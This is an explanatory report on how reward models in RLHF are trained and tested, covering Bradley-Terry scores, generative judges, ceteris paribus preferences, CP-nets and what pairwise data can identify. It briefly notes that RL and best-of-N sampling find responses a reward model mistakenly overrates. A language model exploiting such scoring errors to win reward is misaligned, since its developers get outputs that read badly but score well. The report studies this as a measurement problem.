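# Do Reward Models Learn All-Else-Equal Preferences? How to Test Them and What the Tests Show

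## Reward models and pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is most useful for tasks such as writing poems or giving advice, where no program can check the answer the way a test suite can check whether code runs.

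People's preferences among such responses often depend on the situation, so the same reader may want a list in one place and dislike it in another. Reward models may learn this dependence, or they may learn something closer to a fixed bonus for lists. Testing which they learn requires knowing how their scores are produced.

### Collecting the comparisons

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the response they prefer. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the training record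 holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, recount that RLHF started with AI agents in control problems. In the initial work on language models, from 2019, people chose from batches of four responses, and later work on summarisation switched to pairs. The case for asking people to compare responses instead of grading them is that they find comparing easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, adds that comparisons are often more reliable.

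Many interfaces record more than which response a person chose. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Arena lets visitors declare one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, explains that developers usually reduce the graded answer to a binary one before training. The label "chosen" means only that a response was better than the one beside it, and both may have been wrong.

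Comparisons also depend on what the annotator sees. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and the candidate responses, then rank the responses by how engaging they are. Meta also filters the pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and number of emojis, because a reward model can otherwise learn to reward length itself.

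### From choices to scores

To get from choices to numbers, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any margin into a probability between 0 and 1.

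Suppose a reward model scores one of two responses 2.3 and the other 1.1. The margin is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.77$, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response about 77% of the time. Scores of 102.3 and 101.1 would give the same prediction, and equal scores would give 50%. Because the prediction depends only on the margin, a single score means nothing by itself, and anyone who tests a reward model has to work with margins.

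Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the annotator in the example chose the response that scored 2.3, the loss is 0.26. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.46, and the training step pushes the two scores together more than three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart in the first case. Minimizing the average loss over many thousands of pairs is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score. Meta's Llama 2 added a term to encourage wider margins where annotators strongly preferred one response, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team saw diminishing gains from it and removed it.

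The formula is a working assumption, and its score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the sample they saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that using the formula does not require believing that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

To build this kind of reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number after the model has processed the whole prompt and response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that larger models tend to generalize better to new material. Developers usually train for only one pass through the comparisons, since further passes risk overfitting.

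### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without some such brake the policy tends to find responses that score well and read badly.

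Reward models also have simpler uses. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep those with the highest scores, and train the language model on them as examples of good answers. Best-of-N sampling skips this training step. The system generates N responses to a user's prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

All of these methods search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. An error that changes the margin only slightly on an average pair can determine which of thirty candidates scores highest.

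### Bare scores and written judgments

The reward models described so far output only a number and are called scalar or discriminative. A generative reward model writes text first and derives its verdict from that text. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's language models, describes a typical generative reward model. Given a conversation and two candidate responses, this reward model describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the two.

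A written judgment gives the developer something to inspect, though the text may not be what caused the verdict. Longer judgments also take more computation, as *CAMEL* (2026) points out in proposing to write reasoning only for the doubtful cases. Whether or not they write judgments, reward models can be pointwise or pairwise. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes pointwise models, which score one response at a time, from pairwise models, which compare two and pick the better one.

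Both scalar and generative models are in use in 2026. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes an alternative to scalar models, still calls them the standard interface in RLHF. Meta's chat characters are a large-scale example: a 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model supplies the main reward. The developers of several big open-weight models have moved the other way:

- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. The language model under training also acts as the judge, working from written criteria (a rubric).
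- NVIDIA made the switch in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing evidence that generative models generalise better and are harder to exploit. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) the reward model compares every response with one fixed response from another company's model and averages its scores over the items of a rubric.
- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses comparison with a fixed reference, and trains its generative model with a loss much like the one above.
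- *GLM-5* (2026) combines hand-written rules, learned models that score a finished response, and generative models. The learned scorers are efficient and steady but easier to exploit; the generative ones resist exploitation better and give noisier scores.

It is hard to say how far the strongest closed models follow either pattern, because their makers publish little about this stage. Comparing each response with a fixed reference yields one number per response, so most tests of scalar models also work on systems that compare responses. Giving a reward model explicit criteria raises separate questions, which this report covers later.

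Whether generative or trained reward models are better depends on what one measures. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to do worse than trained ones on reward model benchmarks, which seems to contradict NVIDIA. I think the disagreement is mostly about wording.

 Lambert is describing general-purpose language models that someone prompts to act as judges, whereas NVIDIA trains its judges for the job.

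In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing at five sizes. Half of the judges reasoned in writing before naming the better story, and half gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of story pairs. But when the judges were used to train language models as writers, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. With judge and writer both at four billion parameters, the writer's Elo rating (computed from wins and losses, as in chess) peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge and at 803 under the reasoning judge.

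The two groups also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. "Better" here means rated better by a larger learned judge, which was itself verdict-only, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is an unreliable guide to how a reward model will behave in training.

### Lists in instructions and in a letter of condolence

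Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One response gives the six steps as a numbered list, and another gives the same steps in the same words as a paragraph. Most people would choose the list, because they can keep their place in it while their hands are busy. Now suppose someone asks for a letter to a friend whose mother has died, and the two responses again have the same sentences, one in prose and one in bullet points. Most people would choose the prose, because bullet points make the letter seem businesslike.

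An attribute is a property of a response that can vary while its other properties stay fixed, such as list formatting, length or accuracy. The context is everything besides the response that the judgment depends on, including the prompt, the user's purpose and any stated criteria. In the example, the list formatting changes in the same way both times, but the preference reverses because the context is different.

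A reward model that misses the reversal can make a language model's outputs noticeably worse. Suppose a language model uses bullet points in one in ten of its condolence letters, and a developer uses best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of sixteen candidates. The chance that at least one candidate has bullets is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the reward model gives lists a bonus in every context, and the letters are otherwise about equally good, most of the letters it picks will have bullets.

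It is tempting to blame the single number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the same course, observes that preferences depend on context and framing and have many dimensions, and that RLHF squashes them into one score. *Open Rubric System* objects that such a score hides which criterion drove the judgment. Both complaints are fair, but neither shows that a scalar reward model must ignore context. Its score is a function of the prompt and the response together, $r(x,y)$, and such a function can give the following values:

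| Prompt | List | Prose | Margin, list minus prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset a router | 2.3 | 1.1 | +1.2 |
| Letter of condolence | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

The preference reverses in this example even though each response gets a single score. A reward model cannot produce such a reversal if its score is the sum of a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends only on the response, $r(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$. The prompt's part is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin and lists get the same bonus in every context. Such a reward model might score all condolence letters lower than all instructions, and so look sensitive to the prompt, but it cannot express a conditional preference.

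The architecture permits conditional preferences, but whether training produces them is an open question. Learning them lowers the loss, but sometimes only slightly. In a hypothetical training set, every pair sets a list against prose, and 99 pairs in 100 come from prompts like the router one. People choose at the rates the table implies, preferring the list 77% of the time for instructions and prose 88% of the time for letters. A reward model that has learned the reversal predicts 77.0% of choices correctly, with an average loss of 0.539. One that always scores the list higher predicts 76.2% correctly, with an average loss of 0.549. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss the difference.

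Curating the data can reduce this evidence further. The filter that Nie and colleagues describe guards against rewarding long responses regardless of context, but it presumably also removes some of the pairs from which a model could learn when people prefer a long response.

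## Stating an all-else-equal preference so that it can be tested

The claim "people prefer lists in instructions" has an unstated condition, "all else equal" (*ceteris paribus*). A numbered list with the wrong steps is worse than a paragraph with the right ones, but that isn't evidence against the claim. A tester has to spell out the condition before collecting any scores.

Logicians have worked on how to state all-else-equal preferences since the 1950s. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes one of them, S. O. Hansson, who told his wife, as they discussed which living-room table to buy, that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than any square table that does not differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on. To Hansson, most of the preferences that people express or act on seemed to be of this type.

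### Holding everything else fixed

Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) turned the condition into a formal rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out, von Wright's logic rests on five principles. One is that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A; another is that preference is transitive. The principle that expresses "all else equal" is amplification:

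$$(p > q) \;\leftrightarrow\; \big((p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r)\big) \wedge \big((p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r)\big)$$

The symbol $>$ means "is better than", $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $r$ is any fact that neither $p$ nor $q$ mentions. Let $p$ be "the response is a list", $q$ "the response is prose" and $r$ "the steps are correct". Under this rule, a person prefers lists to prose only if they prefer a correct list to correct prose and an incorrect list to incorrect prose. The same must hold for every other such $r$. If responses have ten other yes-or-no attributes, the person must prefer the list in all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ comparisons, one for each combination of those attributes.

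The rule also doesn't cover comparisons in which something else differs. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, but would rather have the umbrella and boots than the raincoat and no boots. These preferences are consistent because the options in the second comparison also differ in whether they include boots. Likewise, a correct paragraph can beat an incorrect list without contradicting an all-else-equal preference for lists.

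Von Wright gave rules for manipulating statements of all-else-equal preference but said little about what makes them true. Van Benthem and colleagues explain this using an idea from the computer scientists Doyle and Wellman. They sort all possible situations into groups whose members agree on everything that has to stay constant. An all-else-equal preference must hold within every group, and comparisons between groups do not count. The two responses in a controlled pair, which are made to differ in only one attribute, belong to the same group.

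### "All else equal" and "all else normal"

People often use "all else equal" to make a weaker claim. Someone who prefers red wine to white, other things being equal, may still order white with fish. Van Benthem and colleagues call this reading "all other things being normal". The preference holds under normal conditions, and fish is an exception. The statement doesn't cover abnormal conditions or specify which conditions are normal, so whoever makes it has to list the normal ones. If "equal" means strictly equal, this person has no general preference for red wine, because they prefer white when both wines are served with fish.

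The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different awkward case, in which the red wine is poisoned and the white is not. The glasses then differ in more than colour, so all else is not equal and the case doesn't count against the preference for red. The fish does count against it, because it is a circumstance that both glasses share. Testers of reward models meet both situations. A list may lose to prose because the list contains a mistake, in which case the pair was badly made, or because the prompt asks for a condolence letter, in which case the preference itself has changed.

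The unqualified claim "People prefer lists" is usually about normal conditions, which makes it nearly untestable, because a defender can dismiss each counterexample as abnormal. "In instructions, people prefer lists, all else equal" is much easier to test, because it names the context and requires everything else to stay constant.

### Writing down what a preference depends on

Boutilier and colleagues devised conditional preference networks (CP-nets) to record preferences of this form. For each attribute, a person names its parents, which are the other attributes that can change their preference about it. The person then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values, all else equal. The network has an arrow from each parent to the attribute.

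Leaving an arrow out is a claim too. Suppose $X$ is the attribute, $z$ a setting of its parents, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ any two settings of all the remaining attributes. Then for any two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ of $X$,

$$x_1 y_1 z \succeq x_2 y_1 z \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_1 y_2 z \succeq x_2 y_2 z$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Once the parents' values are fixed, nothing else can change the ranking of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Boutilier and colleagues call this conditional preferential independence.

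A small CP-net for the list example has one arrow:

```
Purpose ───► Formatting        Accuracy
```

| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting | the purpose is instructions | list over prose |
| Formatting | the purpose is a condolence letter | prose over list |
| Accuracy | none | accurate over inaccurate |

Take the purpose to be instructions. Four kinds of response are possible, which makes six pairs, and the tables settle four of the pairs directly:

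- accurate list over accurate prose
- inaccurate list over inaccurate prose
- accurate list over inaccurate list
- accurate prose over inaccurate prose

Transitivity settles a fifth comparison, in favor of an accurate list over inaccurate prose. The sixth comparison, between accurate prose and an inaccurate list, remains undetermined because each response is better on one attribute and the net doesn't specify how much each attribute matters. Most people would surely prefer the accurate prose, but no set of all-else-equal preferences for lists and for accuracy implies that.

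Arrows between two attributes of the response can settle such trade-offs. *CP-nets* gives the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup and red with the vegetable soup. Those three preferences rank all four dinners, with fish soup and the wrong wine above vegetable soup and the right one. Something similar would happen if people preferred inaccurate instructions in prose, perhaps because a tidy list makes mistakes more convincing. Accurate prose would then beat inaccurate prose, which would beat an inaccurate list, and this would settle the sixth pair.

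The purpose has no preference table of its own, because the user supplies it and nobody is choosing between a router manual and a letter. Calling the two purposes equally good would make the preferences circular. Among accurate responses, instructions in list form would beat instructions in prose, which would tie with a letter in prose, which would beat a letter in list form, which would tie with the instructions in list form. Boutilier and colleagues show that no ranking can satisfy a net of this kind. The context therefore has to stay outside the ranking, as a condition. Reward margins already meet this requirement, since they compare two responses to the same prompt.

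### One reversal is enough

The purpose can reverse a preference for lists, and perhaps so can other factors that nobody has thought of. The economist Amartya Sen described the general problem in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). He called a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable change in their factual assumptions would make them revise it, and non-basic otherwise.

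Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes Sen's example of someone who says that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. If they would not say so when the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, the judgment is non-basic, meaning that they do not hold it in all conceivable circumstances. Someone who stands by the judgment in every case put to them has still not shown it to be basic, because nobody has considered all conceivable circumstances. Sen concluded that some value judgments can be shown to be non-basic, but none can be shown to be basic.

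*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to the comparisons that train reward models. In many of these, perhaps most, annotators make non-basic judgments. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice about etiquette varies from place to place.

A single reversal in a well-made test, if it holds up on repetition, shows that a preference is conditional, but no amount of testing can show that a preference holds everywhere. So a testable claim has to specify the range of cases it covers. An example is "Lists beat prose in household instructions of three to ten steps, whether or not the steps are correct and whatever the tone." A tester can work through the cases this claim covers and could find that it fails.

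### The condition on reward margins

To turn such a claim into a condition on scores, write $y(v,s)$ for a response with formatting $v$ whose other attributes have the setting $s$, and $x_c$ for a prompt that sets up context $c$. The reward margin for lists is

$$m(c,s) = r\big(x_c,\, y(\text{list},s)\big) - r\big(x_c,\, y(\text{prose},s)\big)$$

A reward model has an all-else-equal preference for lists in context $c$ if $m(c,s) > 0$ for every setting $s$ in the stated range. The definition also applies to people under the Bradley-Terry model. If a share $P$ of people choose the list, their margin is $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

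The average attribute effect is the mean of $m(c,s)$ over all the contexts and settings in a test. A positive mean is a weaker requirement than an all-else-equal preference, because the positive values of $m(c,s)$ only need to outweigh the negative ones in total.

Suppose people's margin for lists is +2 in instructions and −1 in condolence letters, whatever the other attributes, so 88% of people choose the list for instructions and 27% choose it for letters. In a test with equal numbers of each, people's average margin is +0.5. A reward model with a margin of +0.5 in both contexts matches that average exactly, but its margin has the wrong sign for letters, which are half the cases. It scores bulleted condolence letters above prose ones and predicts that 62% of people would choose the bulleted version.

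Even the target, people's average preference, depends on the mix of prompts in the test. If nine prompts in ten ask for instructions, the average rises to +1.7. If one in three does, the average is zero, although people have clear preferences in both contexts. The result also depends on whether the tester averages margins or choice rates. With equal numbers of each context, the average margin is +0.5, but people choose the list 57.5% of the time overall, which corresponds to a margin of about +0.3. An average effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the mix of prompts and the scale.

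There are prompts for which an average is the best possible answer. "Write up these notes for Sam" might be a request for instructions or for a letter. Pitis and colleagues take expected utility as the ideal, and on that assumption the right margin between two responses is a weighted average over the contexts $z$ that the prompt leaves open:

$$\Delta(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta\big((x,z),y_1,y_2\big)$$

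Here $\Delta$ is the difference in utility between the two responses and $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of context $z$ given prompt $x$. If instructions and letters are equally likely, the margin should be $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = +0.5$. So the reward model in the example is right about the ambiguous prompt. Its mistake is giving the same answer when the prompt states the purpose.

### A dispute about averages in political science

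Political scientists have argued over a very similar average. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher sets at random. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed summarising the results with the average marginal component effect, which does not depend on a particular model of how people choose. It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one of its attributes changes, taken over the option's other attributes, the options it faces and the people choosing.

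*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an attribute can have a positive effect even when most people prefer the alternative and every respondent is individually rational. Researchers often read a positive effect as a sign that most people prefer the attribute.

In an invented election, candidates either support or oppose a new tram line, and either have or lack experience. Three of the five voters want the tram line but put experience first, so the tram line only breaks ties. The other two oppose the tram line and put that first, with experience breaking ties. All the candidates' attributes are random. For each of the first three voters, supporting the tram line raises a candidate's chance of getting the vote by 25 percentage points, because the tram line matters only when the candidates are equally experienced.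 For each of the other two, it lowers the chance by 50 points. The average effect is $(3 \times 25 - 2 \times 50)/5 = -5$ points. Yet if two candidates differ only on the tram line, the one who supports it wins by three votes to two.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average because it equals the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share, however much voters' preferences vary or interact. Real elections also almost never offer a choice between candidates who differ in only one respect. In the invented election, supporting the tram line lowers a candidate's vote share by five points on average. Abramson and colleagues are right about what the majority prefers, but a campaign manager would want to know the effect on vote share.

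Part of the defence also applies to reward models. The responses that compete during training differ in many ways at once, and a developer who wants to know whether training will fill a chatbot's output with lists needs something like an average. A candidate has to take one position in front of all the voters, so averaging across contexts is a reasonable compromise. But a chatbot can use a list for the router and prose for the letter, so a reward model that averages across contexts makes an avoidable error when the prompt states the purpose.

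### Three standards

Testers can hold a reward model to any of three standards, which ask for progressively more information about people:

- **Right average:** the model's average attribute effect matches people's, over a stated mix of contexts.
- **Right sign in each context:** the model favours the same value of the attribute as people do, context by context.
- **Right size in each context:** the model's margin also matches people's margin.

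| | Instructions | Condolence letters | Average | Standards met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | |
| Model A | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | average |
| Model B | +0.5 | −3 | −1.25 | sign |
| Model C | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | all three |

Model B shows that the right signs do not guarantee the right average. Only the right sizes guarantee the other two.

The average is the easiest to measure, since a tester can rewrite a large, mixed set of responses and take the mean change in score. It is useful for finding a general leaning, such as one towards longer responses, but it cannot show that a reward model has learned a conditional preference. Showing this requires checking, at least, that the change in score has the right sign in each context. A tester can do so by keeping the same pair of responses and changing the prompt.

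The sign of the margin means little when people are almost evenly divided. If 52% of people prefer the list, their margin is 0.08, and a reward model that leans slightly the other way is barely wrong. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a majority counts as a preference. The tester should also say whether the sign has to be right for every setting of the other attributes, as the strict definition requires, or only on average within the context. If people prefer lists for six-step instructions and prose for one-step instructions, the average within "instructions" will hide the reversal, so the number of steps should be one of the stated conditions.

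The size of each preference matters when attributes compete. The CP-net did not specify whether accurate prose beats an inaccurate list, but a reward model gives every response a number, so it always ranks the two. Suppose that in instructions people's margin is +3 for accuracy and +2 for lists, and that the two effects add up. Accurate prose then beats an inaccurate list by 1, and 73% of people choose it. A reward model with margins of +3 for accuracy and +4 for lists has the right sign on both attributes but scores the inaccurate list higher.

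How strictly to compare the sizes of margins depends on how the developer will use the scores. Doubling every score changes the predicted shares but not the ranking of responses, so it doesn't affect best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the developer can compensate by doubling $\beta$. For either use, a tester could reasonably accept margins of +4 and −2 instead of +2 and −1, as long as the same factor of two applies to accuracy and every other attribute.

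## What pairwise comparisons can identify

Whether a reward model can meet any of these standards depends partly on its training data. Developers cannot infer some facts about people's preferences from pairwise choices, however many they collect.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model of choice unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters produce the same choices. For a reward model, the settings are the scores, so a tester needs to know which sets of scores predict the same choices.

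### An amount that depends only on the prompt

Take any reward model and add to each score an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. As noted earlier, such an amount cancels out of the margin:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can therefore never tell the original reward model from the shifted one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when the data narrow it down only to a group of functions that fit equally well. The ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same policy or response. It usually is harmless here, because adding a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Reinforcement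 learning therefore still favours the same policy, and best-of-N sampling still returns the same response.

Shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount can do harm when a developer ranks responses to different prompts on one scale, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models on 1,512 responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses with the highest raw scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. The researchers then subtracted from each score the mean score of other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the margins between responses to that prompt. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

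Three of those six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their training loss does not constrain the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, yet that part evidently carried information about quality. Presumably the networks apply what they learn about good responses in the same way to all prompts. When the data don't determine a quantity, its value in a trained network depends on how the network generalises.

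Comparing responses to different prompts would help identify the prompt-only part of the reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in limiting each comparison to one prompt, though it is unclear how an annotator should choose between a good poem and a good piece of code. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if annotators compare only poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing poems' scores with code's scores.

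### How much people prefer one response

Within a prompt, choices can show how far apart the options' rewards are, as well as their order. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 88% of people choose the list, the margin must be about 2. This works only because people disagree or waver. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices identify only the order. Inferring the margin also assumes that the noise is exactly logistic and that the data contain every pair many times.

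Real preference data fall far short of that. Sun and colleagues report that a dataset with $N$ responses typically has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears in just one. By contrast, the public site where people vote between language models had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. When a pair has only one label, its loss always falls as the margin grows, so training on that pair alone would push the margin towards infinity. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the network's smoothness helps prevent this, because similar pairs must receive similar margins. In effect, the network fits a choice rate over pairs that it treats as similar. If it treats bulleted letters much like bulleted instructions, it will pool their choice rates.

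Even an exact choice rate has more than one explanation. In Xing (2026), *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention they give to the comparison, and $\eta$ is a leaning that has nothing to do with value, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. Choices reveal $\ell$ but not its ingredients. Suppose people's margin for accuracy is +3 in short answers and +1 in long technical ones. They may care less about accuracy in technical answers, or they may have missed the mistakes. A preference that looks conditional in the data can therefore come from a change in attention, and collecting more choices of the same kind will not settle which it is.

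### When no set of scores fits

So far the assumption has been that some set of scores produced the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. For a prompt $x$, let $w$ be the share of records in which response $y$ beat response $y'$, and $w'$ the share in which $y'$ beat $y$. They define the conditional preference distribution as

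$$\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)=\frac{w}{w+w'}$$

If a list loses to prose in 73 of 100 records for the same letter, $\omega(\text{list} \succ \text{prose})$ is 0.27. This proportion is defined whether or not the choices came from underlying scores.

A Bradley-Terry score can reproduce these numbers only if, for any options A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, both log-odds are about 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be about 2, and 88% of people must choose A over C. Xing states the general condition that the log-odds around a loop of any length must sum to zero.

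Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come independently from two separate distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score $r(x,y)=\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$ then reproduces the data exactly. A developer can meet this condition by taking good responses from one language model and bad ones from another. Making each good response by editing a bad one breaks the independence, which Pukdee and colleagues take as a sign that the model may be wrong for the data. The model can still fit, however, because dependent pairs can have the same choice rates as independent ones. And if each response appears in only one pair, the comparisons form no loops, so a conflict can arise only between pairs that the network treats as similar.

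Xing tested the loop condition on votes between language models from Chatbot Arena, with one score per model. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In simulations where scores fitted perfectly apart from sampling noise, that part averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. A single score per model is therefore wrong, but only slightly, because the best-fitting scores lose about 0.003 bits per comparison. The votes mix many prompts and voters, and that mixing could have produced the loops by itself.

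Training goes ahead whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual loss is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted choice rate is from the real one, and $\tilde P$ is how often each pair appears in the data, whichever response won. The result is the closest fit available, and pairs that annotators compared more often count more toward it.

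The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores can rank options incorrectly. In an example from Xing, 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. A wins both of its comparisons, but when all three pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by the sum of their win rates. That sum is 1.28 for B and 1.20 for A, so B ranks first. With the same preferences and formula, A would have ranked first if annotators had compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs.

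More data does not help when no set of scores can fit the choices. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of artificial choices. The first kind came from a Bradley-Terry model. The second was altered so that no scores fit exactly, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training on either kind recovered nearly the same target scores, but the average error in predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry choices and 6.6 for the altered ones.

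### The closest fit for a model that ignores context

The same theorem applies when some score could represent people's preferences but the reward model is too limited to learn it. Suppose again that people's margin for lists is +2 in instructions and −1 in condolence letters, and that half of the comparisons come from each. A context-free score has to use one margin $m$ for both, and its best fit matches the overall choice rate. That rate is the 57.5% worked out earlier, so $\sigma(m)=0.575$ and $m \approx 0.30$. The reward model then picks the list 57.5% of the time in both settings, while people pick it 88% of the time in instructions and 27% of the time in condolence letters.

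The mix of prompts changes the result a good deal:

| Share of letters in the data | Fitted margin for lists | List picked in letters | Extra loss from ignoring context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.30 | 57% | 0.208 |
| 10% | 1.51 | 82% | 0.085 |
| 1% | 1.94 | 87% | 0.010 |

As letters become rarer, the context-free model does worse on them, but its errors there add less to its average loss. With an even mix, its average loss is 0.682, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, so training strongly favors distinguishing the two kinds of prompt if the network can. When only 1% of prompts are letters, training barely favors doing so.

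The comparisons identify both margins here if the prompts show which requests are letters and the data contain enough letters of both kinds. Identification is harder when the data lack the relevant combinations.

### What the data have to contain

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the problem as one of causal inference. A reward model should predict what people would choose if someone changed a response, for instance by turning prose into a list. The training data show only what people chose among the responses they happened to see. Four assumptions are enough to get from one to the other:

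- Consistency. The recorded choice is the one the annotator makes when shown that prompt and those two responses. This fails if, say, the interface cuts off long responses.
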